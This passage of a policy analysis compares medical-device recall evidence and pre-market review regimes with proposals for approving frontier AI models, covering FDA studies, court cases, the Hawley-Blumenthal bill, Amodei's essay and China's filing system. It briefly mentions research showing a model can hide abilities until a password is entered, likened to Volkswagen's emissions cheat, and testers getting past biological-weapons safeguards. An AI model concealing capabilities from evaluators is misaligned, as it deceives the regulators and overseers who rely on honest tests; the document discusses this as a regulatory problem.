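The best-known figure comes from *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011), which examined how the devices in the 113 high-risk recalls from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. Eighty of the devices (71%) had 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) had premarket approval (PMA), and 8 (7%) were exempt from review. Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that the review process needed reform.

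The FDA and an industry group replied that companies had recalled only a tiny fraction of all products, according to Claims Journal's *Recalled Medical Devices Got Quicker Review* (2011). This matters because the study counted only recalled devices and so didn't measure recall rates. HMP Global Learning Network reported that only about 1% of devices went through premarket approval (PMA) at the time. If so, PMA devices were about 1% of all devices but accounted for 19% of the high-risk recalls. The comparison is rough, because the recalled devices may have entered the market years earlier, but it suggests that PMA devices had a higher rate of high-risk recalls than other devices, the opposite of the impression the 71% figure gives.

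*How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that 13 of the 80 devices with 510(k) clearance were Class III devices, which are supposed to go through PMA. This detail is quoted less often but is better evidence for reform. Even for these devices, a stricter review might not have helped. The article notes that PMA trials may have been too small to reveal the faults.

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) starts from devices instead of recalls. It covers all 28,556 devices that entered the market by either route from 2008 to 2017 and follows them to the end of 2019.

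| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices entering the market | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a high-risk recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within 9 years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a high-risk recall within 9 years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Allowing for time on the market, the hazard of a recall (the rate at which devices not yet recalled have their first recall) was 2.7 times as high for PMA devices as for 510(k) devices. For high-risk recalls it was 7.3 times as high, but this estimate rests on only 16 PMA devices, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4.4 to 12.1. Devices with 510(k) clearance made up 97% of all recalled devices, slightly less than their 99% share of devices on the market.

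The recall rate for 510(k) devices has hardly changed since. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, published in July 2026, covers 48,376 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023. Companies had recalled 5,355 of them, or about 11%.

Contrary to Dubin and colleagues, some earlier studies had found that 510(k) devices were between two and nearly twelve times as likely as PMA devices to be recalled. Much of the disagreement may come from how the studies counted devices. A company that modifies a PMA device files a supplement to the original approval, and Dubin and colleagues suspect that some researchers counted every supplement as a new device. One earlier study had nearly 6,000 PMA devices, of which 0.45%, or about 27, had high-risk recalls. Dubin and colleagues found a similar number, 16, among only 310 devices. Comparisons of AI incident rates will likewise depend on whether an updated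 model counts as a new one.

### What recall figures leave out

The FDA sends dangerous devices to strict review, so a high recall rate among them doesn't show that the review failed. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 devices are dangerous by nature, and 12% of them would have a high-risk recall without strict review. Strict review cuts this to 6%, but that is still six times the 1% rate among the other 9,900 devices, which get light review.

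The records would then show 6 high-risk recalls after strict review and 99 after light review. Critics of light review could say that it let through 94% of the recalled devices, and critics of strict review could say that devices it cleared were recalled at six times the rate of the others. Both would be right, but neither figure shows that strict review prevented six recalls. Calculating that requires the 12% recall rate that the strictly reviewed devices would have had without strict review, which nobody can observe once the review is in place.

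A recall also requires someone to notice the fault. Makers of PMA devices more often have to conduct studies and surveillance after approval, so faults in these devices may be more likely to be found. Heavily used devices generate more reports. A low recall rate can therefore mean either that a device is safe or that few people are monitoring it.

Some serious problems never lead to a recall. Dubin and colleagues mention Essure, a sterilisation implant that Bayer withdrew without a formal recall, and morcellators, surgical tools that can spread hidden cancer inside the abdomen. A recall's official grade can also be a poor guide to harm. They judge that DePuy's metal-on-metal ASR hip, which had only a Class II recall, did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler with a Class I recall.

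### Devices descended from recalled devices

Comparisons among 510(k) devices avoid part of this problem because the devices all went through the same kind of review. Two studies from 2023 looked at predicates, the earlier devices on which companies base new ones. US rules allow a company to use a predicate that has had a high-risk recall.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices that had high-risk recalls from 2017 to 2021. It identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had a predicate with a high-risk recall of its own. This percentage has the same weakness as the 71% above, since the sample includes only recalled devices. But the study also matched predicates that had high-risk recalls with similar predicates that had not, and followed the devices based on each. Devices based on a recalled predicate had 6.4 times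 the risk of a high-risk recall, with a confidence interval from 3.6 to 11.4.

Everhart and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, used software to extract the predicates of 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. By the end of 2020, companies had recalled 11.4% of the devices, counting only Class I and II recalls. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices that cited none. Only 0.8% of the sample, about 280 devices, cited that many, and the confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 15.8 points. Devices whose newest predicate was older were recalled somewhat less often.

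Neither study proves that closer review would have caught the faults. A device based on a recalled design may belong to a more dangerous type, or inspectors may watch it more carefully. Still, the predicate's record predicts recalls, exists before the new device goes on sale, and is easy to look up, which is a practical argument for early notice. An AI developer could likewise tell an authority which earlier model a new one builds on, and list that model's known incidents and jailbreaks.

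### Europe and the United States

Another way to study review is to compare countries. In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies certify devices. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) explains that, in the years it covers, these bodies checked high-risk devices for safety, while the FDA also required proof of effectiveness.

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices approved in Europe from 2005 to 2010. Safety alerts or recalls later affected 62 (27%) of the 232 devices approved first in the EU and 11 (14%) of the 77 approved first in the US. After adjustment for device type, company size and other factors, the hazard of an alert or recall was 2.9 times as high for the EU-first group (confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

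This result supports stricter review, but companies chose where to launch, and they may have taken their less proven devices to Europe. The EU-first group also includes 103 devices that had no US approval. Devices launched first in the US already had a record of use when they reached Europe, so their makers may have fixed early faults by then.

Grennan and Town examined one product, coronary stents, in much more detail. These small tubes hold open a narrowed heart artery. They used monthly prices and quantities from many hospitals between 2004 and 2013. European doctors had 39 stents to choose from on average, and American doctors had 11. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier. But Americans had better evidence. Clinical trials had been published for 85% of the FDA-approved stents and only 20% of those sold solely in Europe, and the trials averaged 1,313 patients for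 the FDA-approved stents and 280 for the Europe-only ones.

A larger trial is more likely to reveal a rare fault. If a fault strikes one patient in 1,000, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* patients is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 73% for 1,313 patients and 24% for 280. For a fault that strikes one patient in 10,000, the chances drop to 12% and 3%, so even the larger trials could easily miss it. In practice the chances would be lower still, because some patients in a trial usually receive another treatment for comparison.

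Grennan and Town studied how European doctors responded to the extra testing to see whether it was worth having. When a stent was in an American trial, its use in Europe rose and became steadier over time. Stents outside such trials showed neither pattern. Grennan and Town infer that doctors were learning from the trials. They found practically no sign that doctors learned from ordinary use. At the time, nobody systematically collected data linking each stent to the patient's outcome.

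In the study's economic model, total benefit to buyers and sellers was greatest when trials lasted at least 16 to 17 months longer than the EU required. The US requirement was statistically indistinguishable from this optimum, and longer trials could have raised the benefit in Europe by 3–7%. Monitoring after sale would raise it by 15–18% in the extreme case where monitoring taught doctors as much as trials did and cost nothing extra. The argument for filing after launch therefore depends heavily on someone collecting the data. Both regions required evidence of safety, so the study measures the value of extra evidence about effectiveness and can't show what would happen without a safety check.

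### Medical devices that contain AI

Several studies cover AI-enabled devices, most of which help doctors read medical images. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 of these devices to FDA recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, most of which concerned wrong diagnoses or measurements. Forty-three per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

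Some of that early clustering occurs because recently cleared devices haven't had time for a late recall. But it remains after the analysis accounts for time on the market. An estimated 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two-fifths of the five-year risk fell in the first year.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjustment for the type of manufacturer and other factors. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution about that figure. In its sample of 903 devices, companies had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The researchers then adjusted for other features, such as whether the software came with hardware. For a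 typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with large uncertainty around both figures. Clinical evidence may well reduce recalls, but most of the raw difference could have other causes.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

The studies discussed so far compare different devices. Rogers instead followed device types that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class, and compared each with similar types whose class did not change. If the two groups followed similar trends before the move, a difference that appears afterwards is probably due to the change in rules. This method, called difference-in-differences, comes closer to measuring cause than comparing recall rates does.

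Rogers studied two kinds of reclassification. In 12 cases, the FDA moved a type of device, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II so that companies could use 510(k) instead of PMA. It also moved many simpler products, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I, and their makers generally no longer needed clearance. The moves to Class I are the closest thing in the device evidence to a test of abolishing review before sale.

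After the FDA moved device types from Class III to Class II, patent filings and new device submissions more than doubled. The rate at which new firms entered each device type rose by 600%, from one firm every ten years. Companies with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions the most. Reports of deaths and other serious events did not change consistently, but Rogers's preferred estimate suggests that hospitalisations rose. Matthew Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, wrote in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* that the adverse-event results in an earlier version of Rogers's paper were mixed in sign and somewhat noisy.

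After devices moved from Class II to Class I, reported hospitalisations fell by 61–71% relative to the comparison groups, and prices for procedures that used the devices fell by 32%. Deaths appear to have fallen too, but that estimate is weak because there had been only 0.2 deaths a year per type of device.

One of Rogers's two explanations is maturity. Once engineers know how a type of device fails, they can write standards for it, and an official review adds less. Rogers estimates that a move from Class III to Class II stops worsening safety when the type of device is about 30 years old, and a move from Class II to Class I when it is about 63. These ages are less precise than they look. With a different measure of safety, the effect of age was only marginally significant for moves from Class III to Class II and indistinguishable from zero for moves from Class II to Class I.

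The other explanation is liability. Rogers argues that FDA clearance had protected companies from some lawsuits, and that they took more care when they lost this protection. Safety improved more at large companies, which have more to lose in court, as Shavell's work on judgment-proof firms would predict. Rogers found no improvement in safety after a later relaxation, in 2015, which affected devices that had never had this protection.

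The results show that less review can coincide with more safety when the product is familiar and the courts are ready to intervene. They don't show what would happen if the FDA relaxed the rules for a typical pacemaker, because it chose low-risk device types to move to lighter review.

### When approval blocks lawsuits

The liability explanation depends on pre-emption, the doctrine that federal law overrides state law. Most American product-liability claims rest on state law. The federal device statute bars states from imposing requirements on a device that differ from or add to federal ones, and the Supreme Court has had to decide when a lawsuit amounts to such a requirement.

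In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a pacemaker part that had reached the market through 510(k). The Court let the claims proceed, largely because the FDA had checked only that the device was equivalent to an older one and had set no specific requirements for its design. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that had received PMA. The Court barred the claims because the FDA had examined the design itself and required the company to keep to it. Patients can still sue over a PMA device if the company broke the FDA's rules.

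So a company that goes through the stricter review can end up with less liability. One argument for this comes from the majority in *Riegel*, which worried that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device has helped. If a regulator has already weighed both, a verdict that effectively demands a different design could make people worse off.

If meeting the regulator's minimum protects a company from lawsuits, the company loses a reason to do more. In the earlier example of a developer with ample assets and a 60% chance of being sued, a minimum of $20 million in spending on care was enough because the threat of a lawsuit made the developer spend more on a high-harm model. With protection from lawsuits, it would spend $20 million on a high-harm model instead of $60 million, and the total expected cost would rise from $80 million to $120 million. The regulator could instead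 require every developer to spend $60 million, but that would waste money on low-harm models.

The two cases do not fully fit Rogers's explanation. Under *Lohr*, a device with 510(k) clearance seems to have had little protection to lose after 1996, and Rogers's main sample includes 56 types of device that moved from Class II to Class I after that year. But Rogers reports that many 510(k) devices had substantial protection in the 1990s and that some still do. The explanation works only if that protection was large enough for companies to notice its loss.

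A law on frontier models could require approval and still allow lawsuits, or it could give some protection from lawsuits to developers who only file a notice. If the legislature does not decide whether developers are protected, courts may, as they did in the device cases.

### How far the comparison extends to AI models

A device reviewer judges a product for a stated purpose. The FDA had cleared one laser, for example, for warming tissue to relieve minor muscle and joint pain. In September 2025, agency staff warned the maker that promoting the laser for other conditions changed its intended use and required a new notification (FDA, 2025). A general-purpose model has no single stated purpose. Its developer can list some uses, but no developer would intend the worst ones. Even among the recalled narrow AI devices in Ren and colleagues' sample, the most commonly reported problems were with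 how people used the product. An authority could more realistically test a frontier model for a few named dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, than certify it as safe for its purpose.

Reviewers also need the product to stay roughly as it was when they examined it, and medical devices often change after approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* counted 10,766 supplements to 373 PMA devices, or about 29 each, and recalls were more common among devices with more supplements. The problem would be greater for AI models, which developers update often. Similarity to an older product is also weaker evidence for AI models than for devices, because a model built much like its predecessor can have abilities its predecessor lacked.

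Device makers know roughly how many units they have sold, and often who has them. Lee and colleagues studied recalls covering almost 1.8 million units. A model hosted on its developer's own computers is in effect one unit with many users, and a fault or a repair can reach all of them at once, but if the developer publishes the weights, nobody can count the copies. There are also few frontier models to compare. Dubin and colleagues estimated recall rates from 28,556 devices, and even then found only 16 PMA devices with high-risk recalls. Isolated cases such as the 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 can't support that kind of comparison, so governments will probably have to choose a regime for AI without it.

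The largest difference between medical devices and frontier models is how well people understand the ways they fail. Engineers have studied stents and contact lenses for decades, and nobody tries to trick these devices into causing harm, as people do with AI models. By Rogers's reasoning, testing before sale can reveal the most when a technology is young, which favours early review of frontier models. But that is also when reviewers know least about what to test for, so passing a review is weaker evidence of safety.

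One way to handle that uncertainty is to follow the FDA, which by default puts an unfamiliar device in the strictest class and can move it to a lower one as evidence accumulates. A government could likewise start frontier models under demanding rules and relax them later. It would need to set dates for reconsidering the rules, though, because such changes can be slow. The FDA took nearly a decade to move soft contact lenses to a lower class.

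## Approval before release

If frontier models were subject to demanding rules from the start, developers would need some form of approval before release. Anyone who proposes this has to decide what the developer submits, who runs the tests, how much proof is enough and what happens when the model changes.

### The parts of an approval scheme

*Certified Safe* (2024) answers these questions in the most detail. It adapts the process the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft. An imaginary Federal AI Administration supervises any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 operations, and the developer needs the agency's consent to move from one phase to the next.

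| Phase | What the developer provides | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The computing power it plans to use | Whether the model needs certification |
| Before training | The design, training data and timetable, forecasts of the model's abilities, and safety and security measures | Whether training may start |
| Training | Test results from intermediate versions, and a plan of experiments | Which requirements the finished model must meet, and whether to pause training |
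| Showing compliance | Results and arguments for each requirement | Whether and on what terms to allow deployment |
| After deployment | Incident reports, repeated tests and notice of changes | Whether to suspend or revoke the certificate |

The agency bases its security requirements on the developer's forecast of a model's abilities. If a model already matches the best existing ones a third of the way through training, the agency can stop the run. Developers have a reason to forecast honestly, because overestimating a model's abilities means paying for unnecessary precautions and underestimating them risks a pause.

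The developer runs most of the tests. The agency gets full access to the model, repeats a secret sample of the developer's experiments and builds up its own private tests. Some scholars propose that governments license private companies to examine the models, an idea known as regulatory markets. *Certified Safe* questions whether a few projects a year could support a competitive market, and argues that the models are too valuable to hand to small firms.

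The standard of proof is a list of requirements called the certification basis. Aviation's requirements are specific. An emergency light, for example, must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The agency has to believe that a model that meets every requirement on its list is ready for release. Where no single test can show that the model meets a requirement, the developer combines several results into a written argument that it does.

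Approval comes with conditions. A deployment card states who may use the model and which safeguards must stay in place, and any other deployment is illegal. A developer whose model fails a requirement can alter the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower release. Drug approvals carry conditions too. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, the FDA can require further trials after a drug goes on sale.

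If the developer later retrains the model to fix a safety problem, it notifies the agency and normally keeps the model on sale while the agency repeats some of the tests. The harder problem is a developer that gets one version approved and sells another. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with software that cut emissions in the laboratory but not on the road, and regulators found out only when an employee defied instructions and told them. Researchers have shown that a model can likewise hide its abilities until someone enters a password.

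### Two ways to be wrong

An approval authority can mistakenly approve a harmful model or block a beneficial one. The first mistake is much easier to see. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine it had tested for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress responded by requiring evidence of safety before sale and giving the FDA 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended the limit to 180 days.

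People who die while a useful drug is under review seldom know that it would have helped them, and nobody can identify the cyberattack that a delayed AI model would have prevented. A regulator that expects to be blamed mainly for mistakes people can see therefore has a reason to keep testing after more tests are no longer worth the delay.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. A finished model has an 8% chance of being harmful, and releasing a harmful model would cost $900 million. A month of testing catches a harmful model half the time and never flags a harmless one. Each month that a harmless model is delayed costs society $5 million.

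| Months of clean tests | Chance the model is harmful | Expected harm another month would avert | Expected cost of another month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 36.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 4.2% | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.6 | 5.0 |

Society does best if testing stops after three months, when another month would cost slightly more than the harm it averts. If the regulator is blamed for only a fifth of the cost of delay, it counts a monthly cost of about 1 and tests for six months. Judged from the start, the three extra months avert 7.9 of expected harm and cost 13.8.

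A slow regulator isn't necessarily biased, though. If a harmful model would cost 9,000 instead of 900, the right wait is seven months, and the same six-month review is too short. People who disagree about how bad an AI disaster could be will therefore disagree about whether a given delay is excessive, even if they agree on all the other numbers.

Review times can also fall. The FDA's median review of a new drug took 32.5 months in 1980 and 11 months in 2022, even though the agency was approving many more drugs by then. Fees from companies helped, and in 2024 they supplied $2.4 billion of the agency's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety. But an agency that depends on such fees may become too friendly to the companies that pay them.

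### How a veto produces evidence

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has developed the main theory of what approval does besides stopping products. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, he divides the FDA's power into three kinds. Directive power lets the agency order companies to do things, such as meet manufacturing standards. Gatekeeping power comes from its veto. Conceptual power is its influence over the methods of medicine, including the three-phase system of clinical trials.

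The FDA's veto has most of its effect before the agency decides anything. A company may abandon a promising drug halfway through its trials because it expects a refusal, and the news rarely reports this. Companies that hope for approval gather the evidence they think the FDA will want. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which *Certified Safe* quotes at length, Carpenter and Carson Ezell reason that the regulator probably demands more proof than a firm would demand of itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Its competitors face the same demand, so it doesn't fall behind by testing.

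An agency with a modest budget can change the standard of evidence in an industry if companies can't sell without its consent. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* recounts how large controlled studies replaced doctors' testimonials as the evidence for drugs. Carpenter adds in *Reputation and Power* that the FDA's power rests mainly on its reputation for competence and vigilance, which also constrains it. A new AI agency would not have such a reputation.

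In this theory, some of the drugs that companies abandon would have worked, so the power to veto can also cause the second error without leaving any record of a refusal. The extra evidence is useful only if the agency asks for the right kind.

### The doubts of 2024

Carpenter and Ezell doubted that the FDA's approval process would transfer to AI. They argued that approval works where samples are large and risks are well defined, and that frontier AI has neither. Firms might submit false results or become too numerous to oversee. Regulators might also assume that future disasters will be no worse than past ones.

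*Certified Safe* favours approval but concedes much of this. It grades twelve practical problems and finds five of them serious enough to need a lot more work:

- secret deployment, especially inside the company
- writing a complete list of requirements
- proving that a model meets them
- a compute threshold that goes out of date
- delay that weakens American developers

The paper therefore makes approval conditional on better tests, agreed conditions for release and ways to track large training runs. It also recommends protection for whistleblowers and secure handling of company secrets before a scheme starts.

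Both papers are now out of date in important respects. In 2024 no model was thought to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, but developers have since trained models above that level. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order from which *Certified Safe* took its threshold. *Certified Safe* also assumed a new generation of models every one or two years, but in 2026 Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. A six-month review is much harder to fit into that schedule.

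### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it requested, which could include code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

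The bill resembles an approval requirement, but a developer that cooperated fully with testing could release its model whatever the results. The department would run classified tests, using attackers at least as skilled as those the model would face in the real world, and give the developer a report. The bill sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't specify whether the developer must wait for them to finish. If the requirement to "participate" means waiting, a slow department could delay a release indefinitely without refusing it.

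Some of the bill's definitions are very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover ordinary software errors. The minimum fine is small for a firm like Anthropic, which takes in about $185 million a day, but the bill sets no maximum.

The senators intended the programme to supply evidence for a permanent system. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan with recommendations on standards and licensing, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding or direct power of oversight, but calls it a regulatory scheme in practice because of its compulsory disclosure and fines. MIRI, a research institute that worries about human extinction from AI, welcomes the bill in *The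 Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as a foundation for stronger rules. According to the entry for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the bill had not passed when AGORA collected its text in February 2026.

### Amodei's call for a power to block

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay calling for the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body authorised and inspected by the government. Anthropic published a draft bill alongside the essay.

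Amodei had been more cautious in 2023 and 2024. According to the essay, the risks were then too vague for anyone to write good rules, so Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. Its own voluntary policy had shown that requirements on a fixed list can take up 95% of the effort and turn out to matter little, while the list misses some of the largest risks. This is a serious problem for applying Carpenter's theory to AI, because a veto would push developers to produce whatever evidence the list required, whether or not it was useful.

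Amodei changed his mind mainly because of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find weaknesses in software alarmed governments and banks. The cyber risk is now much better defined, which answers part of Carpenter and Ezell's doubt. Amodei writes that biological risks "may soon follow", so the evidence for the other areas is weaker by his own account.

The proposal is also looser than drug approval. The government could block a model if tests showed unacceptable risk, but the essay doesn't say what happens if the government does nothing. If the release could then go ahead, the proposal amounts to advance notice with a government veto. That is still much stronger than the plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator can't block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology stresses. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous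 AI* (2026) reported that Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

### China's review before launch

China has the main working example of review before launch. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must assess its security and complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials examine the service before they accept the filing, so in practice it works much like approval, although the Chinese term, *bei'an*, means putting something on record.

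The provider submits its security assessment, terms of service, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. A technical standard from February 2024 explains what to test and lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The 5% limit guards against excessive blocking, which few Western proposals measure.

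The measures set no deadline for this review, and applicants have commonly waited several months. Even so, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its notice of completed filings, reports 133 new filings in September and October 2026, or about two a day. By October 31 the total was 1,245. Apps that only call a model already on file follow a lighter procedure with local offices, which had registered 955 of them.

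Changes to a service can bring it back to the regulator. A headline in *国家网信办* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, reported that Apple's AI service had completed a filing to add tablets and laptops.

China's experience shows that a government can review AI services before launch without stopping companies from launching them, and that a lighter track for derived products keeps the work manageable. But the Chinese review mostly covers the content a service produces for the public. The standard lists help with biological weapons as a risk providers should watch for, but its detailed tests concern content, and a company can use a far more capable model internally without filing. China's experience therefore provides little evidence about whether officials could judge dangerous capabilities well, or how long that would take.

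### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that nobody knows how safe a model should have to be to win approval. For commercial space launches, the FAA limits the expected number of casualties to 0.0001, but no one can calculate such a figure for a general-purpose model. *Certified Safe* replies that a regulator could instead require developers to keep risk below a clearly unacceptable level and reduce it further as far as is reasonably practicable. Amodei's four risk areas narrow the task. For instance, a law could forbid release if expert testers got past the safeguards against help with biological weapons within a set number of hours. That rule would be usable but somewhat arbitrary, and unreliable tests could still give the wrong result.

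Governments also struggle to hire people who could apply it. About 5% of Americans with AI doctorates worked for the government when *Certified Safe* appeared. The FAA's aircraft certification service alone employs more than 1,400 specialists. Supporters answer that few frontier models would need review at once and that academics could help. An agency would also see results from every developer, which no single company does, so its judgment should improve, but only if the legislature funds it from the start.

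Critics suspect that large developers want an approval requirement because it would keep out competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's plan to letting drug companies design the approval rules for generic versions of their drugs, and expects it to restrict open models. The usual reply is to exempt or subsidise small firms. Several bills apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether this spares them. *Certified Safe* considers the problem easy to solve, which seems optimistic given how sharply market entry rose when the FDA relaxed its rules for some medical devices. On the other hand, the cost of training a frontier model already excludes most companies. Developers of open-weight models have more to fear, because they can't promise to control how others change or use a copy.

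Delay can also hurt defenders. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them, and attackers may get similar help elsewhere during the review. An authority could reduce this harm by approving a limited release to defenders first. The objection is weaker for biological weapons, where Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage over defenders, so early access would do less to protect the public.

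The argument about foreign competitors is harder to answer. *Certified Safe* itself says that in a field where no lead lasts more than a year, even a modest delay may be too much. A rule that covers only release would let developers continue their research and use the model internally, so it would reduce their sales more than it would slow their technical progress. Requiring permission to train, as *Certified Safe* proposes, would slow the research too, but it would also make models harder to steal, which protects a lead. To address foreign competition, Amodei relies on chip export controls and coordinated rules among democracies.

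A government could abuse a veto to reward allies and punish critics. Amodei would limit the power to the four risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but his essay doesn't describe these protections. Obvious ones would be published criteria, written reasons and appeal to a court. The danger would remain without an approval law, because governments have other powers. Two days after Amodei's essay, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

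In the United States, approval would also face a challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring permission before someone may speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law and held that a censor must carry the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a judge. Approval normally puts the burden of proof on the applicant. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of appeals judges treated encryption source code as speech and rejected a licensing rule for exporting it, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

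Defenders of approval can reply that the law would regulate what a model can do, much as drug law regulates what a pill does. People read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody reads billions of numerical weights. The courts have not settled the question. A review limited to dangerous capabilities would be much easier to defend than a Chinese-style review of content. A rule that made the government go to court to stop a release would come closer to what *Freedman* requires.

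## Advance notice without a veto

Under American law, companies planning a large merger must notify the authorities and wait for a fixed time. They may then go ahead unless the government persuades a court to stop them. People who favour advance notice for frontier models hope for a similar system, with most of the benefit of approval and less of the delay. How realistic that is depends on details that the older notice regimes for mergers and new chemicals handled very differently.

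### Mergers: file, wait, and perhaps go to court

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires merging companies to notify both the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and usually to wait 30 days before completing the deal. If an agency wants a closer look, it sends a "second request", a long demand for internal documents and data, and the companies can't merge until 30 days after they have complied. If the agency still objects, it has to ask a federal court for an injunction. In fiscal year 2022, companies reported 3,152 deals and the agencies sent second requests for 47 of them, so nearly all the companies only had to file a form, pay a fee and wait a short time.

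Before 1976 the agencies often had to break up merged companies. The Justice Department challenged El Paso Natural Gas's takeover of another pipeline company in 1957, and El Paso didn't give that company up until 1974.

Congress later created something close to an experiment when it raised the main threshold for notification from $15 million to $50 million, starting in February 2001. A merger below the new threshold was still illegal if it harmed competition and could still be challenged, but the agencies no longer received notice of it. Annual filings fell from 4,926 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,187 in 2002, although the end of a merger boom accounts for part of the drop.

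In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), University of Chicago economist Thomas Wollmann compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. Within each group, he also compared mergers between competitors, which antitrust agencies mostly worry about, with other mergers. A general slump in dealmaking should affect both kinds of merger, so it can't easily explain a gap that opens between them.

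Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost nothing, with no comparable fall for larger deals. Mergers between competitors then became more common among the exempt deals, relative to other mergers of the same size, apparently because companies had noticed the lack of scrutiny. Wollmann's title refers to the cumulative effect of many deals that are each too small to attract attention.

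This is good evidence for notice itself, since the agencies' legal powers stayed the same and only the information they received changed. It doesn't show how much harm the extra mergers did, and some were probably harmless, though Wollmann's later work on American dialysis clinics found worse outcomes for patients after exempt acquisitions. The agencies also had decades of practice in judging mergers, and no authority has comparable experience with frontier models.

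### Chemicals: 90 days and very little data

The Toxic Substances Control Act, also from 1976, requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. Under the original law, the company could begin when the time ran out unless the EPA acted. The EPA could extend the review by up to another 90 days.

A company had to submit any test results it already had, but it didn't have to run any tests. Toxicity tests cost money and might reveal harms, so most companies didn't run them. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the EPA's estimate that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. EPA staff had to predict a chemical's effects from its structure and from what they knew about similar chemicals. They could demand tests, but generally only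 after showing that many people would be exposed to the chemical or that it might pose an unreasonable risk, which was hard to show without tests.

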